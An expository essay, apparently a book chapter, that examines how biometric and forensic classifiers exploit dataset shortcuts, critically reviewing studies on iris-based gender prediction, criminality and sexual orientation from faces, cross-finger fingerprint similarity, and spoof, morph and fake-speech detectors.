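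Make-up is a presentation artefact, but it can affect a program meant to analyse only the iris, because the software that isolates the iris is imperfect. This software finds the iris, unrolls the ring into a rectangular strip and marks where eyelids or lashes cover it. It misses some lashes, and mascara makes them darker and thicker. Even after this step, images of women wearing cosmetics were darker on average than images of men, and a simple brightness threshold separated the two groups with better than 60% accuracy. The same approach did no better than guessing when separating men from women without cosmetics.

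Kuehlkamp and colleagues also trained a network on only the occlusion mask, a black-and-white map of the covered areas, and it reached about 60% accuracy. Networks given the iris pixels did about as well. Removing the lashes from an image therefore does not remove the cue if the shape of the removed area remains visible.

A follow-up, *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, 2018), used 6,240 images of 2,005 people, all taken with one model of sensor, and recorded who wore cosmetics. Each experiment was repeated on 30 random divisions of the data, with no person in both parts. A network trained on ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned to predict gender averaged 63.4% accuracy on the isolated iris and 80.8% on the whole eye region. A simple classifier that used 18 measurements, such as the iris's position, size and brightness, but no detailed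 texture, reached 61.2%.

Make-up explained only part of the network's accuracy. When the training images included no women wearing make-up, accuracy on the eye region fell to 69.0%, still well above guessing. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer also describe earlier work in which another team predicted sex from eyebrows alone with 80–95% accuracy. Eyebrows and eyelids may be good evidence of sex, but predictions based on them cannot show that the iris itself indicates sex.

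To find out how much the iris itself contributed, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer calculated how often each position in the strip was free of lids and lashes. They hid the unreliable positions, using the same mask for every image so that its shape could not help the classifier. Average accuracy was 64.2% without a mask, 56.8% with a moderate mask, and 53.4% with a strict one that kept only positions with a better than 99% chance of showing iris.

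Hiding more of the image also leaves less to learn from, which might explain the fall. The researchers therefore compared a region that usually showed iris with a region of similar area that usually did not, and the second region gave better predictions. They used a mask threshold of 70% for this comparison, so some of the final drop to 53.4% could still come from lost iris area. Even so, the result makes a strong signal in the iris texture unlikely.

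Several other teams had turned to the whole eye region, but the label "iris-only" remained unreliable. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer point out that one "iris-only" study, which reported about 89%, had used crops that included eyelids and eyelashes.

### Criminality from identity photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, reprint their notorious study with a reply to its critics. The study used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. The 730 photographs of men they classed as criminals, including 330 wanted suspects, came from the police or public security authorities, and the other 1,126 came from the internet. Their best network separated the groups with 89.5% accuracy, which they took as evidence that a face can reveal criminality.

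Wu and Zhang looked for artefacts. They cropped the photographs to the face, converted them to grey, evened out the brightness and removed compression noise. They also shuffled the labels at random, and their classifiers could no longer separate the groups. They concluded that the original result was not due to overfitting, which is reasonable, but the test cannot rule out a shortcut because shuffling the labels breaks any link between the label and the source of the photograph, as well as any link between the label and the face.

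Another check added random noise to the photographs to mask the traces of individual cameras. At the highest level, where the noise was visible, the network's accuracy fell to 76.9%. Always answering "non-criminal" would have scored 61%, because 61% of the photographs showed non-criminals. The noise removed almost half of the network's advantage over this trivial rule. The noise also damaged facial detail, so the drop does not show how much the network had depended on the camera.

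Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth were less affected, losing between two and six percentage points. Sensor noise does not change these positions, but expression and the distance between camera and face do, so Wu and Zhang were only partly right to argue that the positions do not depend on the camera. Two of the three measurements that best separated the groups involved the mouth. The angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller in the "criminal" photographs, as expected if the other men were smiling slightly more.

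Wu and Zhang denied building a smile detector. They said they had controlled for obvious expressions, but conceded that they had not controlled for faint ones. They reported that Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, but found those faces somewhat more relaxed. They also acknowledged that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken most of the others for their websites. They had no data on social status and suspected that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. They called accepting court convictions as the truth "a serious oversight".

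They also objected to alarm over the 89% figure. Using China's crime rate of 0.36% and their own error rates, they calculated that a man flagged by the classifier would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They opposed any practical use of the method. None of this makes the original inference valid, because the calculation assumes that the error rates would hold outside their collection.

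Bowyer, King and colleagues argued in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) that this inference fails because every "criminal" photograph came from one kind of source and every "non-criminal" photograph from another. In the terms used for the two scanners, φ is 1, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicts the label.

They found the same flaw in a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy on 10,000 images. The "criminals" were printed mugshots that NIST had digitised with one model of camera and stored in a lossless format. The "non-criminals" were live photographs from five research collections, taken with various cameras and stored as JPEGs. Hashemi and Hall had converted these from colour to grey, whereas the mugshots were grey from the start. The pair had recognised that the sources differed but thought this might have "slightly contributed"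 to the result.

To show how easy such a task can be, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots from the same NIST collection and the same number of faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web. They described each image by the directions of its edges and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. It classified the rest with 95.9% accuracy. They then tested it on 689 portraits from FERET, another research collection. They had no reason to think the people in these portraits were criminals, but the classifier labelled 63% of them "criminal".

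The first step shows that a classifier can reach nearly the accuracy Hashemi and Hall reported by telling two collections apart, although one of the collections differed from theirs. The FERET test is a useful check but weaker evidence of a shortcut, because those portraits were also unfamiliar to the classifier.

Bowyer and colleagues also objected that a mugshot records an arrest, not guilt, and that what counts as a crime varies with place and time. Better photographs would not solve either problem. They asked whether a person's face is supposed to become criminal at birth, on forming the intention, on committing the act or on conviction. They suggested that researchers who were still unconvinced compare identical twins of whom only one had a criminal record, or people cropped from the same group photograph. The second design would use the flaw in the kinship collections as a control,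 because both faces would share a camera and a setting.

They also proposed that journals reject any such study in which each label's images come entirely from a different source. While their paper was under review, a co-author of the 97% study told them that the team and the journal had agreed to retract it. Harrisburg University had also withdrawn a press release about software that supposedly predicted criminality with 80% accuracy. No experiment has shown exactly which cue Wu and Zhang's network used, but Wu and Zhang had the burden of proof and could not meet it with their data.

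### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

The dispute over sexual orientation is less one-sided. According to the broadcaster KQED, Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people from a US dating website. VGG-Face, a network built to recognise individuals, turned each face into features, and a simple classifier learned to predict orientation from them. With one picture per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for human judges. Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men's faces tended to be more feminine in shape and lesbians' more masculine, and they linked this to a theory about hormones before birth.

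In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a different explanation. They noticed differences in make-up, glasses and facial hair in Wang and Kosinski's composite faces, then surveyed 8,000 Americans and found similar differences in the answers. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow identified the lesbian 63% of the time. Using seven yes/no questions, about topics such as make-up, hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, close to the network's score for women.

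They also suggested that camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower and straight women higher, the average faces in their photos will differ even if their bone structure does not. VGG-Face's features should not vary with camera angle or expression, but another researcher had found that they could be used to distinguish happy from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy and to identify faces turned to the right every time.

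The survey shows that presentation contains enough information to match the network's score for women. The people surveyed were not the people in the photographs, so the survey does not show that the network used that information.

Kosinski and Wang replied in *Author Note* that their classifier had done about as well on Facebook pictures, and that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. They added that human judges had done no better on the dating pictures than earlier judges had on standardised laboratory photographs, so the dating pictures were not unusually revealing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues disagreed about the earlier research, citing studies in which human judges did no better than chance once pose, lighting, glasses and make-up were controlled. They also noted that people choose their own Facebook pictures too. The apparent shape of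 the face's outline depends on the camera angle.

Kosinski and Wang accepted that grooming differed between the groups. They said their central concern was privacy, and that a program that exposes someone's orientation is dangerous whether it relies on jaw shape or eyeshadow. This is a fair point, and it shows that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the claim being made. Reliance on grooming undermines the claim about facial structure but not the warning about privacy.

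In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) tested the result on 20,910 new pictures from dating sites, this time of people from many countries. He also trained a classifier on faces reduced to 25 coloured squares, which removes nearly all information about face shape. The table gives the AUC for one picture per person.

| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face features | 0.68 | 0.77 |
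| Positions of points on the face | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The coloured squares predicted the label as well as the positions of the facial features did. Skin tone, lighting and the visible background can therefore predict the label in this collection. The result does not show which of them mattered or whether the other two classifiers used them.

Leuner also tested some of the critics' explanations. Making beards equally common among gay and straight men left the AUC for men almost unchanged, at 0.67, and balancing glasses had similarly little effect. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation, but he had already excluded strongly tilted pictures, and the software that measured the angles may be inexact. He also ran his classifiers on pairs of pictures in which the critics had changed their own appearance and camera angle. Each classifier gave the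 same answer for both pictures in every pair, but this is weak evidence because the pictures showed only three people.

A more serious weakness of Leuner's collection is that sexual orientation was closely tied to the site a picture came from. All the straight people's pictures came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so he added a site for gay men, which supplied 90% of the gay men's pictures he downloaded, and one for gay women, which supplied 93% of the gay women's. If the final selection kept those proportions, the correlation (φ) between site and orientation was above 0.9, and a program that recognised only the site would have had an AUC of about 0.95.

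Leuner's classifiers scored far below that, so they did not identify the site reliably. But differences in image processing, or in where each site's users lived, could have contributed to every score in the table, and balancing beards and glasses does not remove them. The replication therefore confirms that classifiers can predict orientation labels from dating pictures, but it cannot show that the signal comes from the face. In their note, Kosinski and Wang count a later article, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), as a second successful replication. Its title emphasizes presentation, as their critics had.

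## Does AI match different fingers of one person by their ridges or by their capture?

Fingerprint software normally compares two prints of the same finger. In *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to decide whether prints of two different fingers, such as a left thumb and a right index finger, came from one person. It did clearly better than chance, and they concluded that the ridge patterns on a person's ten fingers resemble each other. Ridges probably supply much of the signal, but how much is still open. Each person's prints in the test data came from a single inked card or a single visit, and prints made together can look alike for reasons other than their ridges.

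### How the network compares two fingers

The researchers used a twin network, in which one network processes the two prints separately and a program compares the results. The network was a ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family as the ResNet50 described earlier. It turns each print into 512 numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. If two points are closer than a chosen threshold, the program classifies the prints as coming from the same person.

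Training used prints in sets of three: an anchor, a positive (another finger of the same person) and a negative (a finger of someone else). For each set, the triplet loss is

L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2, 0)

where d(a, p) is the distance from the anchor to the positive and d(a, n) the distance from the anchor to the negative. If these distances are 0.6 and 0.7, the loss is 0.1. It reaches 0 once the negative is at least 0.2 farther from the anchor than the positive is. Nothing in the formula refers to ridges. Any property that the first two prints share and the third lacks will lower the loss.

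Guo and colleagues first trained the network on 525,000 synthetic prints. Each invented person had only one finger in this set, so the network could learn what prints look like but not how a person's fingers relate. The researchers then trained it on 53,315 real prints from 927 people, taken from two NIST collections, SD300 and SD302, and a collection of contactless images. They tested it on prints from 133 other people, 23 of whom came from SD301, a third NIST collection not used in training. NIST's matching software identified one person in both SD301 and SD302, so the researchers removed that person from SD301.

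They also required the two prints in every test pair to come from different "sampling events". In SD301 and SD302, this meant different device codes. In SD300, it meant different impression types, with one print rolled and the other plain (made by pressing the finger flat).

| Test collection | People | Prints | What differs within every pair | What all of one person's prints share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
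| SD300 | 90 | 1,787 | Rolled or plain impression | One inked card |
| SD302 | 20 | 2,746 | Device code | One visit of about 93 minutes |
| SD301 | 23 | 3,170 | Device code | One visit of about 100 minutes |

The AUC was well above 0.5 on all three collections, but lower on SD301 than on the other two. Guo and colleagues had expected this difference because SD300 and SD302 had also supplied training data. The network did better than chance for every combination of fingers, including fingers on opposite hands. We can't tell from this whether it matched ridges or traces of capture, since a trace left by one visit would also affect all ten fingers.

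*AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique*, Columbia University's announcement (Evarts, 2024), gives the best-known figure, 77% accuracy for a single pair. According to the project page of the Creative Machines Lab, which ran the study, half of the pairs were two prints from the same person, so guessing would have scored 50%. In an investigation, nearly all pairs would come from different people. If the network makes errors equally often on both kinds of pair, a search through 1,000 suspects would flag about 230 innocent people and miss the culprit 23% of the time.

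Using several fingers at once gives better results. In a simulation, Guo and colleagues compared up to three prints from each of two people and cut the number of leads more than tenfold. They suggest that a list of 1,000 suspects might shrink to about 40. The simulation drew on only 20 test people, and they say their system is unsuitable as decisive evidence in court.

They also report "above 99.99% confidence" in the similarity. That figure comes from a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They used it to compare the distances for same-person and different-person pairs. The figure probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats pairs as independent when many of them reuse the same few people. More importantly, the test doesn't show why the distances differ, so a network that recognised inked cards could also pass it.

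### What the controls rule out

A shortcut in this task has to be something that one person's prints share and different people's prints do not. The sensor cannot be a shortcut in SD301 or SD302 if every pair, whether from one person or two, combines prints from two devices, because no pair then shares a sensor. Pairing prints this way also rules out accidents of a single capture, such as a smear on the scanner's plate.

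During training, all three prints in a set came from the same collection. Otherwise, many negatives would have come from a different collection than the anchor, and the network could have recognised them by their background. The researchers also made sure that the anchor and positive came from different sampling events. They describe no such rule for training negatives, but a negative from the anchor's device would only have taught the network that a shared sensor means different people, the opposite of the shortcut at issue.

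The most informative controls removed information from the images. For each kind of reduced image, Guo and colleagues trained a new network on 160 people from SD302 and tested it on 20 others:

- **Binarised images** turn every pixel black or white, which removes shades of grey and most of the background. The network did almost as well as with the original images.
- **Orientation maps** record only the direction in which the ridges run at each point, without their thickness. The result was again nearly as good.
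- **Minutiae maps** record only where ridges end or fork. The network barely did better than guessing.

Guo and colleagues argue that the result for binarised images rules out brightness, background noise and finger pressure as explanations. It is good evidence against the first two, but weaker evidence against pressure, because pressing harder can widen the ridges and enlarge the contact area, and both changes can remain visible in a black-and-white image.

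Capture conditions are less likely to explain a network's success with orientation maps, because ink, moisture and sensor type affect the thickness and contrast of ridges far more than their direction. A network that succeeds with directions alone probably relies on the skin's pattern, which supports the claim that a person's fingers resemble each other. This success is weaker evidence that the network trained on full images also relies on that pattern, since two networks can reach similar scores using different features. Anyone who wanted to use the full-image network would need to know which features it uses.

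The failure with minutiae is not very surprising. Guo and colleagues explain that minutiae are peculiar to a single finger, which is why they work so well for matching a finger with itself. There is no reason for a fork in a ridge on the left thumb to recur on the right index finger.

The researchers also produced heat maps and pictures of the patterns that activate parts of the network. These pointed to ridges near the centre of the print, but such images have limits, which a later section discusses. Lipson, the Columbia professor who supervised the study, was more cautious. He told the BBC, "We don't know for sure how the AI does it", according to CORDIS's *Fingerprints may not be unique*.

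### What one card or one visit could add

NIST's documentation shows what the controls did not remove. The cues below are possible given how people collected the prints, but nobody has shown that the network used them.

SD300, the collection NIST made from 888 arrest cards, raises the biggest doubt. Each card holds both rolled and plain prints. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues divided the collection into 710 people for training, 88 for validation and 90 for testing. Those add up to 888, so there was evidently one card per person. A rolled print and a plain print from the same person therefore came from the same card, and very probably from the same scan, because NIST cut the individual prints out of whole-card scans. Every different-person pair came from two cards, so in the terms of the two-scanner example, the correlation (φ) between "same card" and "same person" is 1.

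Prints on one card are likely to share the amount of ink, the officer's technique and the condition of the paper. They also share a scanner. NIST used two models of Epson flatbed, and if each had scanned half of the cards, prints from two different people would have shared a scanner model about half the time. The rule "same scanner model, same person" would then be right for 75% of balanced pairs without using the ridges. The even split between scanners is hypothetical, and the network may not be able to distinguish them, especially after the researchers shrank the images to 224 pixels. Still, the example shows that requiring different types of impression does little to exclude capture in SD300. The experiments with binarised images and orientation maps can't exclude it there either, because they used only SD302.

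In SD302, different device codes usually mean different machines, but each person's prints all come from one visit. *NIST Special Database 302* (Fiumara, Flanagan and colleagues, 2019) describes how volunteers moved round a hall of stations in September 2017, spending five minutes at most of them and finishing the circuit in a single round of 93 minutes. Two prints from different "sampling events" could therefore be less than ten minutes apart.

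Skin condition is the most obvious thing that would persist from one station to the next. *Deep Learning in Diverse Intelligent Sensor Based Systems* lists it, along with pressure, among the main sources of variation between images of the same finger. This variation is a nuisance in ordinary matching, which is the paper's concern, but it could help the network in cross-finger matching. Someone with dry hands may leave broken, faint ridges on every sensor that day, and someone with sweaty hands may leave thick, merged ones. A habit of pressing hard could have a similar effect. Binarisation preserves some of these differences, but orientation maps should remove most of them.

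Device codes U and V stand for the same model of scanner. Code L contains unprocessed captures from device B, so an L print and a B print could come from the same moment. Device R recorded flat prints of several fingers at once during the first few sessions, and device S replaced it for the remaining volunteers. No one gave these multi-finger prints on both devices, so a pair that combines one from R and one from S must come from two people. If Guo and colleagues included both devices, the network could have learned this, although it would have affected only a small share of the pairs.

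SD301 was collected separately, so good results on it make it unlikely that the network had merely memorised peculiarities of the other two collections. Guo and colleagues call their success on it "very strong proof" that the similarities are robust and universal. But SD301 was a rehearsal for SD302, designed to mimic the full event with the same kind of circuit in a single round of 100 minutes (Fiumara, Flanagan and colleagues, 2018, *NIST Special Database 301*). It also shared several device models with SD302, including two small single-finger scanners. Testing on SD301 can therefore show whether the network depends on a particular hall or group of volunteers, but not whether it depends on the prints coming from one visit.

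A software error also left a processing trace in SD301 by saving some images from stations run by the FBI and the test facility as JPEGs. If the error affected whole stations, it would not favour same-person pairs. It could do so only if it affected some visitors more than others, and the documentation doesn't record whether it did.

Padding is another possible explanation. Guo and colleagues added borders to make every image square before resizing it, so the width of the border reveals the shape of the original crop, which may depend on the size of the finger, the device or how someone cut up the card. A border could also survive binarisation, just as the outline of the covered area still revealed cosmetics in iris images after software had removed the lashes. The minutiae result counts against this explanation, because those maps probably had the same borders, and a strong cue there should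 have lifted their score well above chance. The random cropping and stretching of training images should also have weakened the cue.

Some of the signal could also come from physical traits other than the individual ridge pattern. Two fingers of one person always match in sex and age, while fingers of two people often don't, and a network might use finger size or ridge width to tell them apart. In experiments on demographic groups, which the researchers ran for a different purpose, networks trained and tested on men alone could still match fingers, so sex cannot be the whole explanation. Each test set had only eight people, though the researchers repeated the experiment with five different sets.

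The orientation maps make it more likely than not that different fingers of one person have similar ridges. The SD300 score should count for little until someone separates the effect of the person from the effect of the card, which matters because 90 of the 133 test people came from that collection.

### An old resemblance, newly measured

*Could AI improve forensics by finding similarities in fingerprints?* (Duboust, 2024) quotes Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science at the University of Lausanne, as saying "There is no discovery". Champod said experts had known since the early days of fingerprinting that general patterns, such as loops and whorls, are more alike within a person than between people. He also said the researchers had not tested partial or distorted marks of the kind found at crime scenes. Guo conceded that smudged prints could cause problems.

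In KSL's *Are fingerprints unique?*, a republished CNN report, Guo replied that nobody had systematically measured or used the resemblance to this degree. He said his team was the first to trace it explicitly to the direction of the ridges at the centre of the print, and the first to try matching different fingers automatically.

These positions are compatible. If the general patterns on a person's fingers are related, a network trained on pairs of fingers should do better than chance, and the old knowledge makes a ridge-based explanation more believable. It also suggests comparing the network with a simple program given only each print's pattern type (loop, whorl or arch), which would show how much the network adds. Guo and colleagues give examples of correct matches between different pattern types, so pattern type can't explain every answer, but a handful of examples can't show how much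 of the AUC it explains.

Simon Cole, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, questioned the method's practical value. He told CNN that police routinely record all ten fingers, so a crime-scene mark would rarely come from a finger missing from the file. The method might still help to link two crime scenes when the police have no suspect, if it works on poor-quality marks.

### How "similar" became "not unique"

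The paper's central claim is that a person's fingers have similar prints. It presents this as a challenge to the assumption that no two prints are "alike", a word that can mean either "similar" or "the same". The university's headline went further, saying AI had discovered that "not every fingerprint is unique". CNN reported that the 77% accuracy was "seemingly disproving" uniqueness.

The stronger version soon reached lawyers. *AI Disrupts Established Forensic Fingerprint Analysis* (Nott, 2024), an article in *Criminal Legal News*, repeated in its subtitle that not every fingerprint is unique. By December the claim had entered the research literature. Gold and Cuellar (2024) wrote in *How Often are Fingerprints Repeated in the Population?* that the experiment showed prints from two fingers "can indeed be the same". Their estimate of how large a population must be before two people share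 a print is based on assumptions that Francis Galton made in 1892, not on the network's results.

Guo and colleagues did not look for identical prints and found none. Their network gave the wrong answer for nearly a quarter of single pairs, which would be unlikely if a person's prints were the same. Minutiae, the details that examiners use to tell fingers apart, were almost useless for linking one finger to another, which also suggests that a person's prints differ. According to Cole, experts had always known that prints from different people, and from the same person, are similar. He said this does not refute the claim that no two are exactly alike, which he called "unproven but intuitively true".

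Eric Ray and Glenn Langenburg, who host a podcast about fingerprint examination, objected within days of publication. According to the description of their episode, Double Loop Podcast's *Fingerprints Proven by AI to Not Be Unique!* (2024), the paper's real findings are "a far cry" from the headlines and from what the university and the author had told the public. Such headlines persisted, and in November 2025 the forensic consultant Bowers (2025), in *Forensics*, was still warning readers that a new article's title about fingerprints not being "truly unique" was misleading.

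### A second study, with irises

*Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics* (So, Lis and colleagues, 2025) reported the next test. Its team included Lipson and Judah Goldfeder, both co-authors of the 2024 paper. They used about 100,000 fingerprint images and 7,000 iris images of 274 people, from a collection made by two American universities. They used 80% of the people for training, 10% for validation and 10%, or about 27 people, for testing. Their networks again learned to place images of one person close together and images of different people farther apart.

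| Pair to match | Result |
|---|---|
| Two different fingers | Above chance, but below the best AUC in the 2024 study |
| Left and right iris | AUC of 0.91 |
| One finger and one iris | Slightly above chance |

So and colleagues treat the iris result as clear evidence that a person's two irises are related, contrary to the usual assumption in iris recognition. Their paper describes no rule that separates sessions or sensors, so the two eye images in a same-person pair may have come from the same camera within seconds of each other. They could share lighting, reflections, focus and pupil size. The paper also doesn't mention isolating the iris from the rest of the eye. The researchers attributed many missed matches to poor image quality, reflections, and eyelids or lashes that covered the iris. If lids and lashes were visible, the network could also have matched those, or the make-up on them.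 The 2024 fingerprint study reported lower scores but had far better controls, so it is stronger evidence about ridges than the iris AUC of 0.91 is about irises.

The fingerprint experiment by So and colleagues did nothing to exclude capture traces, yet it scored lower than one that took steps to exclude them. This counts slightly against the capture explanation, because if those traces were a powerful cue for matching fingers, it should have scored higher. But So and colleagues had about a third as many people and did not train on synthetic prints first, and they suggest both as reasons for the gap.

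The near-chance result for fingers and irises fits either explanation. A fingerprint scanner and an iris camera leave very different traces, so a network would find little in common even if it relied entirely on capture. There is also no strong reason to expect ridges and iris texture to be related. So and colleagues suggest that more data might reveal a link. If it does, they will need to show that the link isn't due to something like the date of the visit, which could affect both sensors.

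The two studies also differ on which features the fingerprint networks use. So and colleagues visualized the patterns that activate their network and saw shapes resembling minutiae in the deeper layers. In the earlier study, minutiae alone were nearly useless.

### The experiment that would decide it

To separate the effect of the person from that of the visit, researchers need prints from the same people on at least two dates, preferably months apart, with the same set of sensors each time. They could then run two tests on different fingers. In the first, both prints in a same-person pair would come from one visit, as in the existing studies. In the second, every pair, whether from one person or two, would combine prints from different visits. Both tests would use the same people, fingers and sensors.

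If the network reads ridges, its AUC should be about equal in both tests, because ridge patterns don't change in a few months. If it reads moisture, pressure or anything else tied to the visit, its AUC should fall towards 0.5 in the second test. A partial fall would give a rough measure of how much the visit contributes. Some skin conditions, such as a manual worker's worn ridges, last from one visit to the next, so the researchers should repeat both tests with orientation maps.

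A cheaper version of this test could use old police cards. NIST has published collections of paired cards, and *NIST Special Database 30* (Watson) describes each pair as two separately captured sets of prints from one person. The collection of 216 pairs mentioned in the first section has more people than all of Guo and colleagues' test sets combined. Without retraining the network, researchers could use it to match a rolled left thumb with a plain right index finger, first on the same card and then across the two cards. A large drop in AUC across cards would mean that much of the SD300 result came from the card. If the AUC stayed about the same, ink, paper and scanning could not explain it. Skin condition would remain a possible explanation for any pair of cards made on the same day.

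## Do detectors of spoofs and fakes recognise the forgery or the recording?

The wrong evidence is harder to define for a forgery detector than for a fingerprint model, which should clearly rely on ridges instead of ink. A good forgery may differ from a genuine item only in how it was made, so a detector ought to use traces of production, such as the dots of a printed face or the faint patterns left by an image generator. But a dataset can also contain production traces that have nothing to do with forgery. If the genuine photographs are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, a detector can tell them apart by their compression.

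A practical test is whether a trace still separates genuine items from forgeries when both are captured and stored in the same way. A gelatine finger can look different from a real one even on the same scanner, but a difference in file format disappears once all the pictures are saved in the same format.

The criterion can mislead because processing can also destroy real evidence. If a detector fails once every picture has the same compression, it may have relied on compression differences as a shortcut, or the compression may have erased the traces of forgery.

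### Fake fingers, printed faces and new sensors

In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a silicone finger. Developers report the share of attacks a detector accepts and the share of genuine presentations it rejects, and often average the two. Suppose a detector accepts 200 of 1,000 fake fingers and rejects 20 of 1,000 real ones. The average error is 11%, which obscures the 20% error rate on fakes.

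Much of the public data comes from LivDet, a series of contests in detecting such attacks. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses the LivDet 2021 fingerprints to test detectors on fakes made of unfamiliar materials, on an unfamiliar sensor, and on both at once. The separate tests are useful because a failure means something different in each.

If a detector fails only on new materials, it has probably learned what particular materials look like, such as the bubbles in one kind of gelatine. It is too narrow, but it is still using features of the forgery rather than an acquisition artefact. A failure on a new sensor is harder to interpret, because it may come from either a shortcut or the ordinary loss of accuracy on an unfamiliar device. If the detector still ranks fakes above real fingers on the new sensor, much of the problem lies in the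 threshold, which a laboratory can reset.

Good results on a single sensor do not rule out a shortcut. When real and fake fingers go through the same scanner, a model cannot use differences between scanners to separate them, but it may still use differences between recording sessions. An operator who records all the fakes on a separate day may clean the plate more often or place each finger more carefully. Testing on fakes made from new materials would not expose this cue if the same operator recorded them in the same way.

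Detectors of face spoofs have a similar problem. An attacker may hold a printed photograph or a phone up to the camera, and the flatness of the paper and the pixel grid of the screen come from the attack. But if researchers film real people in an office and stage the attacks in a laboratory, a detector can learn to tell them apart by the wallpaper, which is not part of the attack. The visible edge of the paper does come from the attack, so it meets the criterion, but it is a less reliable cue because a careful attacker can keep it out of the frame.

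### A detector for dead eyes

An attacker could also use a dead person's eye. Trokielewicz, Czajka and Maciejewicz (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Cadaver Iris*, described what they believed was the first detector for this attack. They used 574 near-infrared images from a collection covering 17 dead people, taken between 5 hours and 34 days after death. They added 256 images of living people, taken with the same model of camera so that the detector could not tell the two groups apart by camera model.

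The eyes were still presented differently, because metal retractors often held the dead people's eyelids open. The researchers asked the living volunteers to open their eyes as wide as possible, but none of them had retractors.

Heat maps from a network trained on the full images showed which regions most influenced its answers. In one correctly classified dead eye, the map highlighted the metal retractors. In another, which had no visible metal, it highlighted the distorted eyelids. The network misclassified a dead eye with neither feature as living.

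By the criterion above, the metal is not evidence of death. Surgeons use similar instruments on living patients, and an attacker could hold a dead eye open another way. Distorted eyelids are less clear-cut, since anyone who presents a dead eye has to open it somehow.

The researchers then cropped each image to a circle with 1.2 times the radius of the iris and trained the network again. Its accuracy on people not in the training data rose from less than 95% to 100%. Removing a shortcut usually lowers the score on data that contain it, but here the metal appeared in only some of the images, so a network that depended on it probably did badly on the rest. Cropping may also have helped by making the iris larger in the network's input.

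In the main experiment, the researchers repeated the training with 20 random divisions of the people. Accuracy averaged 98.9%, and the AUC was 0.9994. Most of the difficulty came from images taken five hours after death, when the eye has changed little. For images taken at least 16 hours after death, with a suitable threshold, the detector caught every dead eye and rejected about 1% of living ones.

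Cropping did not remove every difference in capture. The images of dead eyes were less sharp on average, which the researchers thought might be due to difficult conditions or inexperienced operators. The border of the iris also blurs after death, so the network could have used decay, poor focus or both. Its scores became more confident as the time since death increased, which favours decay, because there is no obvious reason for focus to get steadily worse. But the images of dead eyes came from only 17 people, so a few individuals could have strongly influenced that trend.

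*Beyond Mortality* (2026) studies the same problem with a larger collection and D-NetPAD, an established detector of iris attacks, and reports that the detector needs few examples to learn to recognise dead eyes. D-NetPAD receives only a cropped iris region, which should exclude most of the metal.

### Morphed faces after printing and scanning

A face morph blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. If a passport office accepts it, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. Blending can leave doubled edges around the eyes or hair and unusually smooth skin. It also disturbs the sensor noise (PRNU), because the software warps and mixes pictures that may come from different cameras.

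Some offices accept a printed photograph and scan it. Printing and scanning blur fine detail and cover the original cameras' noise with the scanner's. Doubled edges are more likely to survive than the cameras' noise. A detector that works on digital files may therefore do much worse on scans, even if it never used a shortcut.

Printing and scanning can also become a shortcut. Suppose a collection has 500 genuine photographs, all digital, and 500 morphs, 450 of them printed and scanned to make the attacks realistic. The correlation (φ) between printing and label is 0.90, and a detector that labels only the scanned photographs as morphs is right 95% of the time. The same detector would flag every applicant at an office that scans all applications.

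To prevent this, a developer needs genuine and morphed photographs in both digital and scanned form, with the same printer, scanner, cropping and compression for both classes. At border control, software can also compare the passport photograph with a new picture of the traveller. This comparison relies more on whose face the photograph shows than on how it was made, so traces of printing should matter less.

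### Silence in fake speech

Researchers usually measure detectors of fake speech by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 0%.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that the genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019, the most established dataset for detecting fake speech, had much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training data, so the synthesisers produce little silence.

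As a baseline, the researchers built a small network whose only input was the length of the opening silence in seconds. Its equal error rate was 15.1%. They also trained four stronger networks, with and without the silence. The table gives the equal error rates on the evaluation set.

| Network | Silence kept | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
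| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Without the silence, all four networks did worse than the small network that received a single number, though RawNet2 was only slightly worse. Using random 2.4-second pieces of the recordings, which often left out the beginning and end, raised the error rates of the ResNet, CNN and LSTM to between 19% and 25%.

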